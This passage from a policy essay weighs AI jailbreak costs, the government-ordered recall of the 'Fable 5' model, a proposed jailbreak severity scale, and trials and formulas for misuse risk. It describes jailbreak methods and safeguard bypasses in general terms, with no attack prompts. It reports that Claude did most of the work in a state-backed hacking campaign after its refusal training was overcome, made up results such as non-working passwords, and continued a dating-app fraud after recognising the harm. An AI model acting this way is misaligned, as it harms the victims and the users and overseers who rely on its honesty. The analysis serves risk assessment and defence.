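| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations broke Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose without tailoring them to any model. A price based on random search therefore overstates what a skilled attacker would have to pay to break the weaker models.

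The $14,000 figure is an estimate, and FAR.AI did not observe anyone breaking a model at that price. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations would. FAR.AI calculated the cost of finding a jailbreak if they were that common. The figure is therefore a lower bound for random search that depends on the size of the test, and the true cost could be much higher. Another method could cost much less, as the institute's results suggest. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, yet the institute's experts broke that model's cyber safeguards in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, their time would have cost $3,000.

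One reason for the difference may be that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues present the test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure. Failing it is more informative, because it means that cheap combinations of known techniques get past the safeguards. They also acknowledge that their cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and depend on the method of calculation. The simplest method, dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards. A more elaborate estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and gains nothing from near-duplicates, gives $206. The ranking of the models stays the same.

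The team did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, and its cost formula leaves out the price of replacing banned accounts. So $58 is a poor estimate of what it costs to do harm, though it is a fair sign of how weak Grok's safeguards were.

In biology, however, the technical report records no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, states that the $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The scoring may partly explain this. When people checked a sample of responses, they found that the automated graders had missed a third of the successful biological ones. An attack that worked on every request could therefore score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of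 test found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the previous model, Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its biological safeguards while leaving the others as weak as before, or weaker.

### Why some safeguards are stronger than others

There is little evidence that more capable models are better at detecting manipulation. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK institute found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that the classifier monitoring it cannot.

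Effort has made most of the difference. The institute attributes the variation between developers to how much they spend on building and testing defences, and to which models they choose to protect. According to Davies's talk, jailbreaking recent models took from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the developer. Timm and colleagues observe that the strongest safeguards in their comparison came from more than a year of repeated improvement, which Anthropic and OpenAI began in mid-2025. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and has worked on the problem for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about effective defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

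This is encouraging for release because other developers could copy the better defences. In its announcement, FAR.AI goes further and says that methods already in use elsewhere can fix every weakness it found. That is plausible for the known attacks it tested, but the institute's experts have kept inventing new ones. An attacker whom one model refuses can also try another, so a developer's investment in safeguards protects the public less if a comparable model is available for $58.

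Safeguards also vary in strength within a single model. Davies describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have built some classifiers specifically for biology, and these don't cover other subjects. The institute adds that developers can block a category more tightly when it has few harmless uses, which makes cybersecurity harder to safeguard because it has many. Protection also depends on the kind of access, and open-weight models are particularly hard to protect.

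The circumvention premise is therefore best supported for open-weight models and for cybersecurity, where experts have repeatedly needed only hours to break safeguards. It is less well supported for biology on the best-defended closed models, although the institute's specialists have broken those safeguards too. This difference is irrelevant to the strict version of the argument for withholding, but it matters a good deal to the expected-harm version. A successful biological attack could be much harder to undo than a break-in, so a low probability of circumvention in biology may still matter more than a high probability in cybersecurity.

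## Which circumventions justify withdrawal: the recall of Claude Fable 5

If specialists can get past almost any safeguard given enough time, an advocate of withholding has to decide which circumventions are bad enough to take a model out of public use. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a bypass, and Anthropic shut the model down three days after releasing it. The dispute that followed was mostly about how much the bypass mattered.

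### What testers had found before the launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. The two share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes one test of that ability. A model received crashes from an earlier version of Firefox and had to turn one into a working exploit. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88%). Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handles the requests Fable 5 blocks, succeeded in 9%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 could break into an ordinary user's computer. But the UK AI Security Institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them.

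Anthropic's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, and outside red-teaming organisations then failed to find one too, according to the company's launch announcement as quoted by ITPro. Most of the testing used realistic attack tasks, such as writing ransomware or compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that failures could be attributed to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. In a separate test of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average, so the model had often worked on the problem for some time before being blocked.

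The safeguards did less well in testing than "no universal jailbreak" suggests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The claim of "no universal jailbreak" can still be true if the institute's jailbreak unblocked too few kinds of request to count as universal, but CNAS does not say how many it unblocked. Anthropic had not promised to block every jailbreak. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

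### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

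According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday's events differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, without further details. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection.

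The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use.

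The bypass alone is a poor reason for including Mythos 5 in the recall, because Glasswing partners already had the capabilities that a failure of Fable's safeguards would expose and were using them for defence. The news outlet Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access. Accounts of Semafor's report differ on what the group was suspected of doing. Nolan describes a suspicion that it had used Amazon's jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a suspicion that it had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

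### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to run the administration's AI policy, explained the government's side on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls, which it wanted to lift as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

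Sacks disputed the objection that the jailbreak was minor, saying that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. According to Tom's Hardware, he also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, saying it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and then put keeping its consumer product online ahead of safety. He denied that the order was related to the company's earlier disputes with the administration, which include a lawsuit over the military use of its models.

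This argument is better than it may look, because if only the safeguards keep the public from Mythos, a way around them is worrying even when the first person to use it gets nothing of value. On 12 June it was unclear how far the technique could be extended, and a short pause would have given Anthropic time to find out. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

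The government also did not propose to withdraw every model with a jailbreak. An administration official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a bypass matters in proportion to what it might expose, which would explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on the market after British experts broke its cyber safeguards in six hours. But the official's bar was the capability of the underlying model, and Anthropic disputed a separate point, whether the Fable 5 bypass had actually reached that capability.

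### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a bypass. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

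Anthropic also argued that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. That would be true if the rule covered all models, since the company says every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks. But the claim is exaggerated for a rule that covers only models at the level of Mythos or above, at least until other developers reach that level. After that, the rule would require withdrawing each new leading model as soon as somebody found a narrow jailbreak for it, which usually does not take long.

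Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested its claim about other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

These results are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because Amazon's researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. The same technique might get Fable 5 to find flaws that those models cannot. A more informative test would apply it to software with flaws that only Mythos had found, and compare Fable 5's results with those of the weaker models. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it did not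 describe such a comparison.

### What outside experts made of the report

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In her reading, Fable 5 had repaired flawed code, as defenders ask such models to do every day, and the researchers had then taken several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

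Moussouris's test script seems close to what Anthropic calls a demonstration of an exploit, since testing a repair often means showing that an attack no longer works. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on Fable's ability to write such "proofs of concept". In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said that proofs of concept can give attackers a blueprint but also help security teams protect their systems. He said that only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. He added that nobody could give Fable the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

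Stamos organised the security professionals' open letter, which asked the government to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatures by 14 June and nearly 150 within days, including those of security chiefs and researchers at large technology companies. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders, and that the behaviour Amazon had flagged exists in other leading models, including Chinese ones. Stamos also feared that the order would set a precedent against American models doing defensive research, and other experts expected developers to remove abilities defenders already rely on.

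The letter is good evidence of what defenders stood to lose, but weaker evidence of how severe the bypass was, because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her fellow signatories had not read the report. Any judgment of severity therefore rests mostly on her own assessment. According to Axios, the administration responded to that assessment by calling her a "radical Democrat", which does not address what she said about the code.

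Writing for Luta Security, she made the testable prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model worse at defence.

### The new classifier and the end of the controls

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Moussouris was right about the drawback.

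The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic, which benefits from this judgement, was the one that made it public. The judgement covered the safeguards in place when the government ordered the shutdown, so if Anthropic reports it correctly, the government's own testers did not think the bypass had shown those safeguards to be weak. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure as well, but Anthropic attributes only the general judgement to the agency.

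At a block rate of 99%, a persistent attacker still gets through sometimes, but Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help. When the government lifted the controls, it accepted that a known technique would sometimes work as long as it yielded little, which is close to the standard Anthropic had been defending.

Anthropic then relaxed the rules further with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, by letting every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, as it already did with another model, Opus 5. It still blocked exploits and the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they seldom have the source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 therefore treats much of what Amazon had obtained in June as permitted use. Apart from the exploit demonstration, the recall did not prevent any harm that the company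 still thought worth preventing three months later.

Defenders went without Fable 5 for about 18 days. The Glasswing partners, who had passed Anthropic's vetting, went without Mythos 5 for at least 14. There was indirect harm too. Nolan quotes European politicians who took the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that it could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

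### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to decide how bad the bypass was, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

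| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
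| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it if the rubric understates the danger, for example when the developer has no quick way to fix the flaw. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have a high capability gain, so the assessors would go on to the other axes. The technique might score zero for breadth if it revealed only this vulnerability, but the assessors could still raise the final level because the flaw was so serious. Today the same jailbreak would produce the same answer but no capability gain, so it would drop to CJS-0 even if the technique were public and worked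 at the first attempt.

By Anthropic's measurements, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything described in the report. The scale would have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour if everyone had trusted the measurements and agreed that capability gain was the right thing to measure.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more developers' models. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and a quarter of the score depends on the share of developers affected. A technique that works on the models of all five developers tested gets 2.5 points for this, while one that works on a single developer's model gets 0.5. Anthropic's scale, by contrast, treats a jailbreak as less severe if other models already offer the same help. 0DIN's scale is useful for deciding which weakness the industry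 should repair first, but Anthropic's is closer to what a decision about withdrawing one model requires.

### Who grades, and what the scale leaves out

Whoever chooses the comparison nearly decides the result. In June that was Anthropic, which had a popular product offline. Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer one owned by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The newsletter's author discloses that he helped to found OWASP's AI scoring project, but the objection is still sound. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. That would deal with the company's conflict of interest, but these agencies would not have been neutral in June, when the government was the other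 party to the dispute. The graders would therefore also need to publish enough of their reasoning for outsiders to check.

CNAS proposes a different set of axes. One that Anthropic's draft lacks is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works only for single questions or also for long tasks that the model carries out itself. Resilient Cyber similarly criticizes the draft scale for ignoring where a model is used. It argues that the same technique is far more dangerous against a model with access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. US federal agencies used CVSS ratings for years to set repair deadlines, although the ratings don't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The government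 now sets those deadlines with a method that considers the circumstances.

Adding up the scores on each axis can also mislead. A jailbreak that offers slight help but is easy to find and use could get the same total as one that offers expert help to a few skilled attackers, though a developer might want to respond to them very differently. Discoverability can change within days. The Amazon technique was confidential on Thursday evening, but Fortune was describing it to readers by Monday.

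A less obvious weakness of the capability-gain axis is that its baseline rises with every release. If one developer's model can find a certain kind of flaw without any bypass, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another company's model scores zero, however harmful the ability is. Each developer can then truthfully report that its own jailbreaks add almost nothing to the abilities already available, even as those abilities become more dangerous. Vredenburgh raised this difficulty about judging releases one at a time. It does not make the score wrong for a decision about a single model, since withdrawing Fable 5 could not have taken away abilities that GPT-5.5 also had. But a regulator who used only this score would never have grounds to object to the series of releases as a whole.

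The scale is already affecting how Anthropic reports its tests. Anthropic described Fable 5 as having no known universal jailbreak, but now says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" in Fable 5.1. The new wording is more relevant to harm because it accounts for what an attacker gains, but it would still be accurate if testers had found several jailbreaks one level below critical.

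Even a perfect severity score would not determine when to withdraw a model. In the expected-harm version of the argument for withholding, ease of weaponisation and discoverability affect p, the probability of an attack, and capability gain affects w, the share of the harm that withholding would avert. The scale omits B, the benefit that the public loses. Anthropic promises to begin work on mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Withdrawing the model at that point would be too late to prevent the first attack.

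The events of June suggest a rule that requires less evidence to start a withdrawal than to continue it. A credible report that someone has bypassed the safeguards on an unusually capable model could justify a pause of a few days, while independent graders try the technique on the hardest tasks the underlying model can do. The withdrawal should continue only if they find that the technique gives attackers substantial help they could not get elsewhere. Vetted users, whose access never depended on the broken safeguard, could keep it throughout. Under this rule the government could have asked for a pause on 12 June, and Anthropic would have had a weak case for refusing. But the controls would probably have ended well before the 30th, unless the graders had found something that was not in Amazon's report.

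## From a successful jailbreak to serious harm

The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards meant no harm, and they gained little that they could not have got from weaker models. The attacker premise is about people who do mean harm, and the harm premise is about how much more harm a model enables them to do. Most of the evidence on who attempts misuse comes from developers' own reports. Controlled trials are a better guide to what attackers gain.

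### Hackers and fraudsters who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into "a handful". The group had overcome Claude's refusal training. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

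Claude mostly added labour and speed, since the group relied on publicly available hacking tools. It also made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Monitoring caught the attack because it went on for so long. Anthropic banned the accounts over the next ten days and notified the victims, but the group had already stolen data from some of them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving more varied attackers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another break-in, they used one stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian-speaking espionage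 group had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. Claude helped the activist exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites.

Account checks failed in several of these cases because the attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist ran the campaign on stolen keys for a month. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, often after the attackers had taken the data.

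All the hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. It partly credits the stronger safeguards on those models. That may be right, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period, and attackers who escaped detection would not appear in the report.

Fraud can succeed without any jailbreak. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 real users during two weeks in April 2026. No single conversation revealed the deception, so a filter that reads conversations one at a time had little to detect. In a few cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still continued.

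None of this evidence shows how often attacks succeed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and about two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware and similar tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The bans show that people try to use AI for hacking, but not how many attacks did damage. Anthropic also warns that the cases it publishes are the most notable ones and not typical.

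### Virologists and extremists

There is much less evidence of intent in biology. Anthropic describes five cases of scientists, some in state-supported programmes, who used Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, but it does not claim that any of them meant harm.

In one case, the biology classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for work to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers and used another company's model for whatever Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

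In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because of the classifiers on stronger models, the researcher could do this work only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. A third user got Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

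The safeguards therefore held where Anthropic had designed them to. Judging the remaining cases required knowing what the scientists intended, which a classifier cannot establish. Anthropic concludes that only vetted access can make such capabilities safe to offer. The cases show that determined people will go to some trouble to get round restrictions on AI help with dangerous viruses, but they are weak evidence that anyone has used a model to work on a weapon.

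Extremists use chatbots. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, discusses a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he may have used AI in the planning, but the details are not public. An attacker's use of a chatbot does not show that he had to get around a safeguard, or that the answers went beyond what a search engine would have found.

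Tests suggest that the safeguards may have been a weak obstacle. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked four popular chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. All four helped, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism.

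### Measuring what a model adds

To measure capability gain, researchers need to compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt the same task without it, ideally assigned at random. They can report the gain as the ratio of the two success rates or the difference between them. Tripling the success rate from 1% to 3% adds two successes per 100 attackers, while tripling it from 10% to 30% adds 20.

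*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Because the classifiers were off, the trial comes close to measuring what a novice would gain from a successful jailbreak.

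The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for the group that ran the trial, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. The individual tasks provided more evidence. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

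Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice was partly to blame for the result. Many people had taken the result as a sign that the need for practical skill, which a chatbot cannot teach, protects the world from amateur virologists. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for assembling DNA, only 29 used the right pieces and method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, a respectable rate for beginners. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger gain. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue from laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills.

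AI already helps much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written, multiple-choice and programming tasks in biology. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, despite the models' safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists this result beside two 2024 studies that found no significant gain and a later test in which performance was 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't establish a trend, but the older results are a poor guide to current models.

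The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial of AI's use in hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people, half of them with access to AI, to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the harder two. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The safeguards inconvenienced participants more than they stopped them. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

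These modest gains are hard to reconcile with a lone activist getting into 14 organisations. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic chose its most striking cases and had no comparison group. The trials also used models from 2025 and concentrated on people below expert level. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's report had many AI agents working in parallel. *Beyond Automation* (2026) found a clearer benefit in a less scripted test. People doing open-ended penetration testing performed better on average with AI, though they also strayed more often into systems they had no permission to test.

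Trials are also slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By the time the results of such a trial are published, developers have usually replaced the models it tested.

### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

Even a good measurement of capability gain describes only what happens once an attacker has the model's help. A release decision must also account for how many attackers will get that help. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine the two.

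The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get answers to them past the safeguards, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work. Banning testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer only tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds the time a separate team needed to get a new one to their recorded hours. The resulting curve of answers against effort is more informative than the effort needed to find a first jailbreak, because an attacker may need hundreds of answers.

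Next, the developer estimates the yearly harm from one kind of attack:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from one success. The function p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates R with and without the guarded model, and the difference is the risk that the release adds.

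The calculation measures safeguards by the time they add to an attack. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days in total, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If only one in ten would-be attackers is willing to spend that long, the safeguards have in effect stopped the other nine.

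Finally, the developer keeps testing after release, because outsiders may find a jailbreak that the testers missed. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards its limit. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still had to carry out long projects, so a response within a month was soon enough.

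That reasoning applies far better to biology than to hacking. The ShinyHunters affiliates needed about three hours to take over a victim's cloud systems, so a repair a month later would have been useless. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method doesn't work for harms that need few requests or happen quickly. The method also covers only novices with less than $30,000, which leaves out state-sponsored groups.

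They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. One of the weaker assumptions is that a release does not change the number of attempts. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most at the beginning of an attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think this early help may have motivated them to continue. If so, a model could lead people to attempt attacks they would otherwise never have started.

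### When an extra 0.2 successes a year is too many

As a simplified example, suppose people make 100 attempts a year at some kind of attack. Without the model, 1% succeed, and with its help, 3% do. If the developer withholds the model, one attack a year succeeds, and if it releases the model without safeguards, three do.

Now suppose that safeguards stop 90 of the 100 from getting any help, and that those 90 do as well as they would have done without the model. The expected number of successes is then

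90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.03 = 1.2

A guarded release therefore adds 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. Multiplying this rate by the damage from one success gives the harm that withholding would avert each year. In the expected-harm version of the argument for withholding, this harm is compared with the benefit the public would lose.

If the attack is a fraud that costs its victims $1 million, the guarded release adds $200,000 a year in expected losses. A model with millions of users could easily be worth more than that, and banks and courts can return some of the money. The developer can also learn from the first frauds and improve its safeguards.

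The same attack numbers would be unrealistic for pandemics, because they imply one engineered pandemic a year without any AI. Suppose instead that there is one serious attempt a year, with the same chances of success. The guarded release then adds 0.002 pandemics a year. If each would kill 10 million people, that is 20,000 expected deaths a year. Over ten years, there is about a 2% chance of a pandemic that withholding would have prevented. The deaths could not be reversed, and the first failure may kill millions. A developer would need an enormous benefit to justify this risk, and it could keep most of that benefit by withholding only the dangerous parts of biology.

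The 0.2 depends heavily on the inputs. The first row below is the original example with 100 attempts, and each other row changes one assumption. The two multipliers are only illustrations because they come from the biology trials, which measured performance on tasks rather than attacks.

| Assumption | Successes a year with guarded release | Extra compared with withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.2 | 0.2 |
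| Help multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 instead of 3 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Help multiplies it by 4.16 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Safeguards stop 99 people instead of 90 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| A universal jailbreak gives all 100 people help | 3 | 2 |
| Release attracts 20 more attempts, and a tenth of all attackers get help | 1.44 | 0.44 |

The errors can also compound. With the smaller multiplier and safeguards that stop 99 people, the release adds about 0.004 successes a year. With the larger multiplier and a universal jailbreak, it adds about 3.2, roughly 750 times as many. If each success is a fraud, even the higher figure means losses of about $3 million a year, so a developer could reasonably release the model without knowing which estimate is right, but if each is a pandemic, the decision may depend entirely on which estimate the developer believes.

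How long a jailbreak lasts also matters a good deal. If everyone can use a universal jailbreak for one month of the year and the safeguards work as before for the other eleven, the release adds 0.35 successes instead of 0.2, assuming attacks are quick enough to finish within the month. The month of failure adds almost as many successes as the other eleven months combined.

Every row also uses an assumed success rate of only 1% for attackers who cannot use this model. If a rival's model would give them the same help, withholding this one prevents much less harm.

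## Does withholding a capability prevent its misuse?

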